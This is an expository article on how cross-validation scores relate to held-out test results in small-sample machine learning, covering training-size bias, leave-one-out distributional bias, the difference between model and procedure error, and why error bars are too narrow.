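# Cross-validation scores and held-out test results in small-sample machine learning

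## Training data, test data and cross-validation

Cross-validation is a method for estimating how well a predictive model will do on new cases when a researcher has none to test it on. The researcher divides the existing data into parts, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. Researchers in medicine, psychology and neuroimaging rely heavily on the method because each case is a person they had to recruit, and a study may end with fifty or a hundred of them. When the model is later tested on cases that had no part in building it, the score rarely matches the cross-validation score, and the difference can be large.

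A model here is a rule that takes the features of a case (a patient's age, blood values, measurements from a scan) and predicts its label, such as whether the patient has a disease. In training, an algorithm adjusts the rule until its predictions fit cases whose labels the researcher already knows.

### The score on the training cases

A model's score on its own training data does not show how well it will perform on new cases. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, stores the training cases and gives each new case the label of the stored case most like it. Each training case is most like itself, so the model scores 100% on its training data, even if the labels are random.

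Less extreme models have the same fault to a smaller degree. Suppose a linear regression is fitted to n cases with p features, and the label is a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². The average squared error is σ²(n − p − 1)/n on the training cases and σ²(n + p + 1)/n on fresh labels for those same cases. With 60 cases and 10 features, these errors are 0.82σ² and 1.18σ². With 40 features they are 0.32σ² and 1.68σ², so the training error understates the error on fresh labels more than fivefold. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that noise in the training data influences both the fit and its evaluation. The statistician Bradley Efron named the difference between the two errors "optimism" in 1986.

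### Setting cases aside

The direct remedy is a held-out test set, made up of cases from the same source as the training data that are set aside before any modelling and scored once at the end. Because their noise had no influence on the fit, they give a fair estimate of the finished model's performance. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, describes a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". An external test set, with cases from another place, time or population, is a harder test because its cases may differ systematically from the training data.

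The word "validation" can mislead readers who move between fields. Many machine-learning papers use "validation set" for cases that guide choices during development, while medical papers often use "validation" for the final check. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) proposes keeping the word "test" for data that play no role in development. Stone preferred "assessment" because "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

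In a small study, holding out test data leaves few cases for either training or testing. If a researcher with 60 patients holds out a fifth of them, the model trains on 48 and is tested on 12, so a single patient changes the test accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

### Sixty patients in five folds

K-fold cross-validation uses every case for both training and scoring. The researcher splits the cases into k parts, called folds, trains on k − 1 of them and scores the model on the remaining one. This is repeated until each fold has been used once for scoring, and the k scores are averaged.

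Suppose that 20 of the 60 patients have a disease and 40 do not, and that the researcher wants five folds. A random shuffle within each group puts four diseased and eight healthy patients into every fold, an arrangement known as stratification. Numbering the patients 1 to 60 after the shuffle, the five rounds might run like this:

| Round | Patients who train the model | Patients it is scored on | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
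|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13–60 | 1–12 | 9 of 12 | 75.0% |
| 2 | 1–12 and 25–60 | 13–24 | 8 of 12 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1–24 and 37–60 | 25–36 | 10 of 12 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 1–36 and 49–60 | 37–48 | 7 of 12 | 58.3% |
| 5 | 1–48 | 49–60 | 9 of 12 | 75.0% |

Each round trains a new model from scratch, producing five models in all. Each patient's data helps train four of them and test the fifth. The mean of the five accuracies is 71.7%, which equals the overall accuracy (43 correct predictions for 60 patients). The two figures match because the folds are the same size. With unequal folds, the researcher has to weight each fold's accuracy by its number of cases to get the same answer.

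The researcher then usually discards the five models and trains a sixth on all 60 patients. This is the model the paper describes and a hospital might use, but no patients were left over to test it, so the 71.7% serves as the estimate of its accuracy. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, showed for linear regression that the cross-validation score estimates the average error of models trained on many such datasets better than it estimates the error of the one model trained on the actual data. The five rounds are also not independent experiments, because any two of the training sets share 36 of their 48 patients.

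### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It means little unless the share of each class is also reported. In the example, 40 of the 60 patients are healthy, so predicting "healthy" for every patient would give an accuracy of 66.7%. The model made 43 correct predictions, three more than this baseline.

Another commonly reported measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of diseased patients a model correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging varies. The area is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, calculated it by hand for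 a radiologist's ratings of 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing every abnormal scan with every normal one gives 2,958 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the abnormal scan has the higher rating and as one half if the ratings tie. The total is 2,642, so the AUROC is 2,642/2,958, or 0.893.

The rule that calls everyone healthy ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. But AUROC does not measure how often a positive prediction is correct, which depends on how common the disease is. Baygin and colleagues constructed two cohorts in which the same classifier has an AUROC of 0.934. At a fixed threshold, 94% of its positive predictions are correct in the cohort where half the patients have the disease, compared with 47% in the cohort where 5% have it.

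AUROC is harder to combine across folds than accuracy. Each fold in the example has 4 × 8 = 32 pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient, which gives 160 pairs across the five folds, whereas the full cohort has 20 × 40 = 800. The researcher can average the five AUROCs, or pool the 60 predictions and compute one AUROC from all 800 pairs. But 640 of the pooled pairs compare predictions from two different models, which may not use quite the same scale. According to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), pooling can bias the estimate badly, while averaging removes that bias but gives a noisy estimate in small datasets. The paper favours holding out each positive–negative pair in turn, which would require 800 rounds of training here.

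### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out cross-validation is k-fold cross-validation in which every fold is a single case. With 60 patients it takes 60 rounds, and each model trains on 59 patients, almost as many as the final model will have. Keeping the training set this large makes the method attractive when data are scarce.

Leave-one-out cross-validation forces the researcher to pool predictions across folds when the measure is AUROC, because AUROC compares diseased patients with healthy ones and each fold contains only one patient. This pooling can bias the result. In a sample of 60 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, the training set has 19 diseased patients out of 59 (32.2%) when a diseased patient is left out and 20 out of 59 (33.9%) when a healthy one is. A model that finds nothing useful in the features predicts the share of disease in its training set, so it assigns every diseased patient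 a slightly lower risk than every healthy one. Its pooled AUROC is 0, when it should be 0.5.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random data, where every model's true AUROC is 0.5. Penalised logistic regression, a standard method that pulls its predictions towards the average, had a mean AUROC of 0.23. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.48. They correct the bias by dropping one random training case from the class opposite to the held-out case in each round. This fixes the share at 19 of 58 in the example above, and it brought the AUROC on random data back to about 0.5. Across 49 real datasets, it raised the median AUROC for logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. A leave-one-out AUROC well below 0.5 in a small study is therefore more likely to come from the validation design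 than from a model that has learned the opposite of the truth.

### Where the method came from

Splitting a sample to check a regression dates back at least to a 1931 educational study by Larson. In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), Arlot and Celisse credit leave-one-out to Allen (1974), Stone (1974) and Geisser (1975), who worked independently. Allen's version was PRESS, a regression criterion that Golub, Heath and Wahba treat as identical to ordinary cross-validation. Stone presented his version to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973 and acknowledged earlier work, above all by Mosteller and Tukey, who had described the procedure in 1968 and remarked that it "squeezes the data almost dry". Geisser developed his because he believed, as he explained in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), that statisticians spent too much effort on parameters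 and too little on observable quantities. He also introduced k-fold as a substitute for leave-one-out that needs less computation.

Stone's addition was to use the score to choose models as well as to assess them, and most of the later problems come from this use. Nearly every algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model. A full set of these values is a configuration. Researchers commonly cross-validate many configurations and keep the one with the best score. This winning score depends partly on how good the configuration is and partly on luck. Stone already saw that assessing such a choice fairly takes a "two-deep" analysis, now called nested cross-validation.

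### Bias, variance and the sign of the gap

If a thousand research teams each recruited 60 patients from the same population and ran the same five-fold procedure, their scores would differ. The bias of the procedure is the average of those scores minus the quantity the teams want to estimate, and its variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their average. An unbiased procedure with high variance can still give a single team a misleading score. Textbooks also use "bias" and "variance" to describe a model's predictions, which is a separate matter. A model's predictions may be stable while its score varies widely because few cases are used for scoring.

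A team that reshuffles its 60 patients into new folds can measure how much the cross-validation score varies with the split, but not how much it would vary with a different sample of patients.

Cross-validation has a known bias even when done correctly. Arlot and Celisse show that, for a fixed algorithm, the expected score depends only on the number of cases in each training set. Five-fold cross-validation on 60 patients therefore estimates the performance of models trained on 48. Most algorithms improve with more data, so the score is slightly pessimistic for a model trained on all 60, an effect known as training-size bias. Stone noticed this bias in leave-one-out cross-validation and considered it a minor drawback. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) describe cross-validation as nearly unbiased but often highly variable.

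The gap is the cross-validation score minus the test score, on a scale where higher is better. A model with 72% accuracy in cross-validation and 65% on the test set has a gap of +7 points, and a positive gap means that cross-validation was too optimistic. Statisticians mostly work with errors, where lower is better, so the sign flips. When Arlot and Celisse write that the bias of cross-validation is usually nonnegative, they mean that it overstates the error, which corresponds to a negative gap in accuracy.

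### What counts as small

No fixed number of cases makes a dataset small. A dataset of sixty patients is small by any standard, but one of several hundred can have the same weakness, depending on how the cases divide and what the researcher does with them.

The size of the rarer class often matters more than the total sample size. Baygin and colleagues use a constructed cohort of 120 people, 20 of whom have the condition. A 15% held-out set has 18 people, about three of them positive, so missing one patient lowers the measured sensitivity (the share of positive cases the model detects) by about a third. An unlucky draw may leave only one positive case in the test set, and a model that misses it can still show 94.4% accuracy. The size of the rarer class also limits the number of folds, since a researcher with eight positive cases cannot put one in each of ten folds.

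Repeated measurements of the same people increase the sample size without adding much evidence. Baygin and colleagues use 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the effective sample size is close to 30. If segments from the same person correlate at 0.6, the usual approximation makes the 600 segments equivalent to about 48 independent cases.

Adding features has the opposite effect, as the regression formula above suggests. With 10,000 features of pure noise and 60 patients, about ten will pass a significance test at the 0.001 level by chance, and an algorithm cannot tell them from real signals. Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 cases and 1,000 features, only four of them informative, in which the usual error bars on a cross-validation score fail.

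The number of configurations compared also matters, because each score is noisy. When a researcher compares 200 configurations on the same 60 patients and keeps the highest score, that selection tends to inflate the result. This doesn't happen when the researcher settles on one model in advance and scores it once.

### Four sources of a gap

Cross-validation and test scores can differ because they estimate different quantities. Cross-validation evaluates models trained on 48 patients, while the test set evaluates one trained on 60, which tends to make the cross-validation score lower than the test score. If the test patients come from another hospital, the model is also tested on a population absent from the folds, which usually has the opposite effect.

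Chance can raise or lower both the cross-validation score and the held-out test result. On a test set of 12 patients, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will typically score about 13 percentage points above or below that figure, a larger error than most of the biases researchers hope to detect.

Leakage occurs when information from the cases used for scoring affects the model or the choices made in building it. For example, if a researcher picks the 20 features that best separate all 60 patients and only then divides the patients into folds, the patients in every fold have already influenced the choice of features. The cross-validation score is then usually higher than the held-out test result, and the difference can be very large when there are many candidate features.

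Selection bias arises when a study reports the best of many cross-validation scores. Because the scores are noisy, the best one is partly due to luck, even if every fold was run correctly, and that luck does not carry over to new patients.

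## Deciding which error the score should estimate

The 71.7% from the sixty-patient example can be an estimate of the accuracy of the model the researcher trained on all 60 patients, or of the average accuracy the same training method would reach across different samples of 60 patients. Cross-validation is better at estimating the average. In some settings it gives almost no information about how the particular model differs from that average.

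Let D be a training set of n cases, f_D the model that an algorithm produces from it, and L the loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions. For a classifier, L is usually 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For a regression it is usually the squared difference between prediction and label. The model error is the average loss of f_D over new cases (x, y) from the same population, while D stays fixed:

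model error(D) = E[ L(f_D(x), y) | D ]

The procedure error is the average of that quantity over all the datasets of size n that the researcher might have drawn:

procedure error(n) = E[ model error(D) ]

Suppose a thousand teams each train a model on their own 60 patients and then test it on a million more. Their thousand results are model errors. They might range from 20% to 31% and average 25%, which is very nearly the procedure error. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) uses "estimate" for the procedure error, which is a fixed number, and "predict" for the model error, which is random because it varies with the training set.

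### A theorem for least-squares regression

The clearest result is for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear regression by minimising the squared error on the training cases. Bates and colleagues assume that each label is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. They prove that, given the features of the training cases, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error. So if several teams trained on patients with identical features, the teams with unusually good cross-validation scores would not have better models, on average, than those with unusually bad ones.

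The model error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, because it equals σ² plus a measure of how far those coefficients lie from the true ones. The cross-validation error depends on the labels only through the residuals, the differences between the training labels and the values the full regression fits to them. Adding any linear function of the features to the labels changes the coefficients in every fold but not the errors on the left-out cases. Cross-validating on the residuals instead of the labels therefore gives the same score. With Gaussian noise, the residuals and the fitted coefficients are independent given the features, so the cross-validation error and the model error are also independent given the features.

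The theorem implies that if a second team had patients with exactly the same features and recorded labels with fresh noise, its cross-validation score would be as informative about the first team's model as the first team's own score.

The condition "given the features" leaves room for only a small link between the score and the model error, through a lucky set of features that might improve both. When the numbers of cases and features grow in proportion, the variance in model error from label noise shrinks like 1/n, while the variance from the features shrinks like 1/n². With 100 cases, 20 features and σ² = 1, the paper's formulas give an average model error of 1.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 from the label noise and 0.01 from the features. In a simulation of that size, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the model error was below 1%.

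Because the two are nearly uncorrelated, the expected squared distance between them splits into three parts:

E[(CV − model error)²] ≈ (E[CV] − procedure error)² + Var(CV) + Var(model error)

The first part is the squared bias, the second is the noise in the score, and the third is the spread of model errors around the procedure error. A researcher who wants to estimate only the procedure error can leave out the third part. In the example with 100 cases and ten folds, the squared bias is about 0.001 and the variance of the model error is about 0.008. The variance of the score is at least 0.033, the value it would have if the 100 squared errors were independent. Estimating the model error instead of the procedure error therefore adds at most a fifth of the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the noise in the score, whichever error the researcher wants to estimate.

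### Beyond least squares

The theorem covers any estimate that stays the same when a linear function of the features is added to the labels. Besides cross-validation, this includes the bootstrap (resampling the cases with replacement) and a single split in which the researcher scores a model on the held-out part and then retrains on all the data. But the proof assumes a linear model, Gaussian noise and a fit without a penalty, and most small medical studies use classifiers, usually with a penalty.

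The evidence for those comes from simulation. With unpenalised logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the correlation was small, though larger than for least squares, and that the score was slightly closer to the procedure error than to the model error. With ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, the correlation rose to as much as 15% when the penalty was strong. That is still only about 2% of the variance. They guess that a penalised model overfits less, so the reused cases behave a little more like fresh ones.

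Random forests may be an exception. In *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, Krupkin and Hardin (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets per setting, with two balanced classes and 10 or 100 features, of which 2 or 10 were informative. Error estimates from cross-validation, data splitting and the forest's own left-out cases were closer on average to the model error than to the procedure error. I would not conclude much about forests from this, however, because the simulation redraws the strength of the informative features in every repetition.

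Some datasets come from easy populations and others from hard ones. The cross-validation score and the model's error both vary with this difficulty, but an average over all the repetitions is a single number and cannot. This design may partly explain why the score is close to the model's error.

The distinction between the two errors matters most in small studies. If the number of features is fixed, the difference between the errors shrinks faster than the noise in the score as the number of cases grows. *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study of cross-validation methods, concludes that using cross-validation to estimate the fixed error of one trained classifier is "problematic and should not be attempted".

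### Training on fewer cases

Even as an estimate of the procedure error, cross-validation is slightly off because of training-size bias. The size of that bias depends on the learning curve, which plots the procedure error against the number of training cases. Suppose the curve is

error(n) = 0.20 + 3/n

The 0.20 is the error that remains with unlimited data, and 3/n is the cost of having only n cases. At n = 60 the procedure error is 0.25. The expected cross-validation error is the value of the curve at the size of the training folds:

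| Design | Cases in each training set | Expected error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five folds | 48 | 0.2625 | +0.0125 |
| Ten folds | 54 | 0.2556 | +0.0056 |
| Leave-one-out | 59 | 0.2508 | +0.0008 |
| Final model | 60 | 0.2500 | none |

For a curve of the form a + b/n, the bias with k folds is b/(n(k − 1)). Going from five folds to ten cuts it by more than half, and adding more folds gains little. With five folds, the bias lowers the expected accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. The error rate of a fixed model on 60 independent cases has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so this bias is too small to detect in a single study.

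Cross-validation typically overestimates the true error, because models trained on fewer cases usually make more errors. In section 3.3 of a well-known paper, Bates and colleagues write the reverse, that the expected cross-validation estimate is typically smaller than the true error. But their own reasoning implies an upward bias, and an appendix to the same paper describes one. Their simulations also show it. In one logistic regression, the true error was 28.7% and the ten-fold estimate averaged 30.4%. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, also states that cross-validation typically overestimates the error.

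Real learning curves can be much steeper than the one above. When Bates and colleagues fitted a lasso (a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero) to 50 cases with 500 features, the true squared error was 2.37 and ten-fold cross-validation averaged 2.61, about 10% too high. With 100 cases, the figures were 1.54 and 1.61. Methods that must find a few useful features among hundreds can change sharply with a handful of extra cases, so the bias is most likely to matter in small studies with many features.

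A researcher can try to remove the bias by measuring the curve at two training sizes. In the example, five-fold cross-validation trains on 48 patients. Leaving out two folds at a time reduces that to 36, where the error on the curve is 0.2833. Assuming the curve has the form a + b/n, Bates and colleagues multiply the difference between the two errors by 1 + (k − 2)/k, which is 1.6 for five folds. The difference is 0.0208, so the correction is 0.0333, and subtracting it from 0.2833 gives 0.25, the curve's error at all 60 patients. With real data both scores are noisy and the multiplication enlarges the noise, so the correction may add more error than it removes when the curve is nearly flat.

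Measuring the whole learning curve is harder still. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013) drew small datasets of 25 cells per class from about 2,550 light-scattering spectra of single cells, and kept the rest to check the models. They also used simulated spectra, which let them test on 40,000 cases per class. The models improved with more training cases, but random error from the equally small test sets could hide the improvement completely. They explain the bias by noting that anyone who reports a cross-validation score for the final model assumes the learning curve is flat between the size of the training folds and that of the full dataset.

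Large-sample theory also gives little reason to prefer leave-one-out over scoring a model on its own training data. Iyengar et al. (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Estimate Out-of-Sample Model Performance?*, find that its advantage in bias is negligible next to the variability of the evaluation. This result doesn't carry over to small studies with many features, where the training error is far too low.

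### When leave-one-out scores below chance

Leave-one-out has the smallest training-size bias, but the shift in class balance that lowers its pooled AUROC can also make its accuracy estimate far too low. Suppose 20 of 40 patients are diseased, and a rule ignores the features and predicts whichever class is more common in its training set. Without one diseased patient, the training set has 19 diseased and 20 healthy patients, so the rule predicts "healthy". Without one healthy patient, it predicts "diseased". Every prediction is wrong, so the estimated accuracy is 0%, but the rule's true accuracy is 50% in a population with equal numbers of each class.

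Austin and colleagues call this distributional bias. If μ is the average label among N cases, leaving out case j with label y_j gives the remaining cases an average of

(μN − y_j)/(N − 1)

A higher left-out label always means a lower training average. With two classes coded 0 and 1, the average differs by 1/(N − 1) depending on which class is left out, or 2.6 percentage points for 40 patients. The training set therefore reveals the label of the left-out case. A rule that predicts the negative of the training average reached a perfect AUROC of 1 on pure noise. Ordinary models' predictions tend to follow the training average instead, so they scored below 0.5 on random data.

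Austin and colleagues also varied the number of cases left out, in simulated datasets of 250 to 300 cases. The artificial rule's AUROC fell from 1.00 with one case left out to 0.55 with 100, so larger folds weaken the effect but don't quite remove it. Unequal classes strengthen the effect. With four cases left out, the rule scored 0.76 when the classes were balanced and 0.88 when one class made up 10% of the data.

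The strength of a model's penalty matters even more. On random data, leave-one-out gave logistic regression an AUROC of 0 at every strong penalty and 0.48 at the weakest, so a researcher who tunes the penalty this way will tend to choose one that is too weak. On the task of predicting immunotherapy side effects from melanoma patients' T-cell measurements, ordinary leave-one-out favoured a weaker penalty than the corrected version did. The best AUROC was 0.817 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.845 with the corrected version.

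The bias had a modest effect on published models. Correcting it raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.697 for a model of preterm birth, and from 0.818 to 0.824 and from 0.796 to 0.817 for two models of chronic fatigue syndrome. In simulations with a real signal, the effect grew as the signal weakened, and the bias can make a weak model look worse than guessing.

Their correction drops a training case of the opposite class. For the majority rule, each training set then has 19 patients from each class, so the rule has to guess and its expected accuracy is 50%. Stratified folds achieve the same when the classes divide evenly among them. For example, five folds of four diseased and four healthy patients leave 16 of each for training every time. When the classes do not divide evenly, some bias remains. On random data, stratified folds of five cases gave AUROCs below 0.45 when one class made up 10%,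 30% or 50% of the cases. For regression, removing one case often cannot restore the average exactly, so the correction only reduces the bias. Austin and colleagues advise against adjusting the predictions afterwards for the training average, because this inflated the scores of some nearest-neighbour models.

In *Recent paper*, a discussion of the work on the forum for the statistical software Stan, one commenter calls the problem long known and names leave-two-out as the traditional remedy. The commenter adds that the bias is smaller for smooth measures such as the log score, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. In the example of the 40 patients, a rule that predicts the share of each class instead of the larger class gives the true label a probability of 19/39, or 0.487, where a fair evaluation would give 0.5. The penalty rises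 only from 0.693 to 0.719, whereas the accuracy of the majority rule drops from 50% to zero.

### Deploying a model or comparing methods

A researcher who compares methods wants the procedure error, because a claim that penalised regression beats random forests with 60 patients is about how the two methods perform on average, not on one particular dataset. Cross-validation suits this purpose, but it can misrank methods because it trains them on fewer patients. Suppose a second method has the learning curve 0.23 + 1.3/n. At 60 patients its error is 0.2517, slightly worse than the 0.25 of the method above. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 48 patients, where the second method's error is 0.2571 against 0.2625, so it would on average rank the two in the wrong order. Leave-one-out would on average rank them correctly, although differences this small would be undetectable in any single study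 because of noise.

A hospital that adopts a model needs to know the model error, because it will use that one model, whose error depends partly on which 60 patients happened to train it. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* recommends the model trained on all samples for future use and treats the cross-validated error rate as the rate to expect from it, but also notes that the estimate applies to the algorithm rather than to any specific model. These statements are compatible because the procedure error is the average of the model errors, which makes it the best forecast for any one model without other information. It does not show how far a particular model's error is from that average.

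Holding out cases gives direct evidence about one model if the researcher does not retrain afterwards. After retraining, the held-out score describes a model that nobody will use, and the theorem above applies to that score as well. If the researcher does not retrain, the hospital gets a model trained on fewer patients and a score based on very few.

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They train a model on one part of the data, score it on the rest, and then repeat the exercise with many other random splits. Their simpler estimator is a weighted average:

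estimate = (S/s² + M/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Here S is the model's own held-out error, s² is the sampling variance of S, M is the average error over all the splits, and t² is the variance of the true errors among models from different splits. The estimate moves towards M when the true errors barely differ, making t² small, and stays close to S when they differ a lot.

They tested this on 300 hourly records of bicycle hire, using another 17,079 records to find the true error. The true squared error was 17,665. With 80 records for training and 220 held out, the model's own score missed it by 2,050 on average and the cross-validation average missed it by 2,040. Their two combined estimators missed by 1,925 and 1,940. The improvement was only about 5%, and the model had still trained on 80 of the 300 records.

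Anyone deploying a classifier also has to decide what counts as a new case. Beleites and colleagues cross-validated a classifier on their full set of cell spectra in two ways. When they split the spectra at random, it recognised 91%, 75% and 89% of the cells from three tumour lines. When they kept each patient or culture batch together in one fold, it recognised only 31%, 38% and 30%. Guessing among the five cell types would give about 20%. A laboratory that plans to run the classifier on new batches needs the second set of scores.

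## Working out how far a score and a test result can differ by chance

A cross-validation score and a test result can differ by ten points or more even when nothing is wrong with either, because both come from a limited number of cases. To judge a gap, a researcher needs the standard error of each score, which is the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates. A short formula gives the standard error of a test result, but the standard error of a cross-validation score is much harder to work out, and the usual error bars are too short.

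### The noise in a test set

Suppose a finished model has a true accuracy of p and a researcher scores it on m new, independent cases. The number of correct predictions then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/m)

In about 95% of test sets, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, p. If p is 80%, a margin of 5 percentage points either way requires 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 245.9 test cases, rounded up to 246.

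| Test cases | Standard error at 80% accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.5 points | ±22.6 points |
| 25 | 8.0 | ±15.7 |
| 60 | 5.2 | ±10.1 |
| 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 |
| 246 | 2.6 | ±5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The true accuracy is unknown, so the simplest interval, the Wald interval, uses the measured accuracy in the formula instead. This works badly for small test sets. A model that gets 12 of 12 cases right has a measured accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. If the true accuracy is 90%, that happens in 28% of test sets of 12, and the Wald interval contains the true value only 71% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Wilson's interval includes every true accuracy for which the measured result would be unsurprising. For 12 out of 12 it runs from 76% to 100%, and with a true accuracy of 90% and test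 sets of 12, it contains the true value 97% of the time.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare the Wald and Wilson intervals with two other formulas and with the bootstrap. Bootstrap intervals also have low coverage when the sample is small and the accuracy is high, so the paper adds pseudo-counts, which are artificial extra observations. Narrow intervals are useful only if their coverage is right, so *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) recommends checking coverage before width.

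AUROC needs a different formula, because it compares pairs of cases and each case appears in many pairs. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper gives one. For an AUROC of A measured on n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

With 10 positive and 15 negative cases and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.096, so the 95% margin is about 0.19 either way.

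### Error bars that are too short

Researchers usually put an error bar on a cross-validation score in one of two ways. The first is to divide the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. In the sixty-patient example, the five fold accuracies have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so the standard error is 4.2 points. The second is to treat the 60 predictions as independent and use the binomial formula, which gives a standard error of 5.8 points for an accuracy of 71.7%. Both calculations ignore the dependence between the folds.

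Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the consequences for brain-imaging studies. He simulated two overlapping classes and trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary, to about 75% accuracy. He compared its cross-validation score with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the error bars calculated from the fold scores and the actual range of errors, in percentage points, both meant to span the middle 90%.

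| Cases | Leave-one-out: error bar | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: error bar | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The 50 random splits, each holding out 20% of the cases, gave slightly more accurate scores than leave-one-out but far worse error bars. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 50 treats the splits as separate experiments, although they reuse the same cases. A researcher can therefore keep shrinking these error bars by adding splits, while the real uncertainty hardly changes.

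Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of scored cases. With 100 cases and an accuracy of 75%, binomial noise alone gives an error of ±7 points. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, which is not learned from the data, the spread of errors stayed very similar. He suggests rough margins of ±15 points for 30 cases, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. The median sample size in the 642 neuroimaging studies he collected was 89.

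He also looked at a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, whose organisers scored each entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. The two accuracies for the same entry differed by around 15 points in either direction. For a model with 75% accuracy, binomial noise in two sets of that size would produce differences of up to about 19 points nine times out of ten, so chance alone could explain the gaps in the competition.

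Scores spread even more widely in smaller samples. In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) simulated studies of 20 cases with a true accuracy of about 90%. Roughly half of the simulated laboratories would have reported more than 95%, and the other half about 85%. To address this, they add a worst-case allowance to the cross-validation error and accept that a classifier has found a real effect only if the total stays below 50%. This guards against false discoveries but does not show how far a particular score is from the true accuracy.

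The problem also affects AUROC. In *Validating the Validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019) reanalysed a large comparison of methods for predicting whether chemical compounds are biologically active. They adapted Varoquaux's simulation to three-fold cross-validation on 300 cases, with a true AUROC of about 0.75. The cross-validated AUROC was often off by more than 0.05. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 79.7% of the time, even with a large multiplier of 4.3 standard errors, the standard choice when averaging only three numbers.

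Very small folds make the average even harder to interpret. In one of the real datasets, the three folds had 18 active and 18 inactive compounds, 2 active and 1 inactive, and 3 active and 3 inactive. A neural network's AUROCs on them were 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56. The AUROC on the three-compound fold can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and random guessing there has a standard deviation of 0.41. The plain average of the three folds is 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but weighting each fold by its number of active-inactive pairs gives 0.68.

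The same shortfall appears on a larger scale in real datasets. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) calculated nominal 95% intervals from fold scores for logistic regression, random forests and decision trees on 1,833 datasets. On average, these intervals covered the true value 55% of the time, and they were about 1.7 times too narrow. A multiplier that allows for the small number of folds raised coverage to 70.4%, so having few folds explains only part of the shortfall.

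### Three covariances and a theorem

Let e₁, …, eₙ be the errors on the n cases in k-fold cross-validation, for example 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The cross-validation error is their average, ē. Bates and colleagues write its variance as

Var(ē) = (1/n)·a₁ + ((n/k − 1)/n)·a₂ + ((n − n/k)/n)·a₃

Here a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ is the covariance between the errors of two cases in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between the errors of two cases in different folds. The usual error bar uses only the a₁/n term and treats both covariances as zero.

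Both covariances are typically positive. Two cases in the same fold are scored by the same model, so if that model happens to be poor, both are more likely to be misclassified. Two cases in different folds are scored by different models, but those models share most of their training data, and each case also helps to train the model that scores the other.

Even tiny covariances can matter because there are so many pairs. With 60 patients and five folds, the formula becomes a₁/60 + 11a₂/60 + 48a₃/60. If the errors for every pair of patients have a correlation of 0.028, the true variance is 2.65 times a₁/60.

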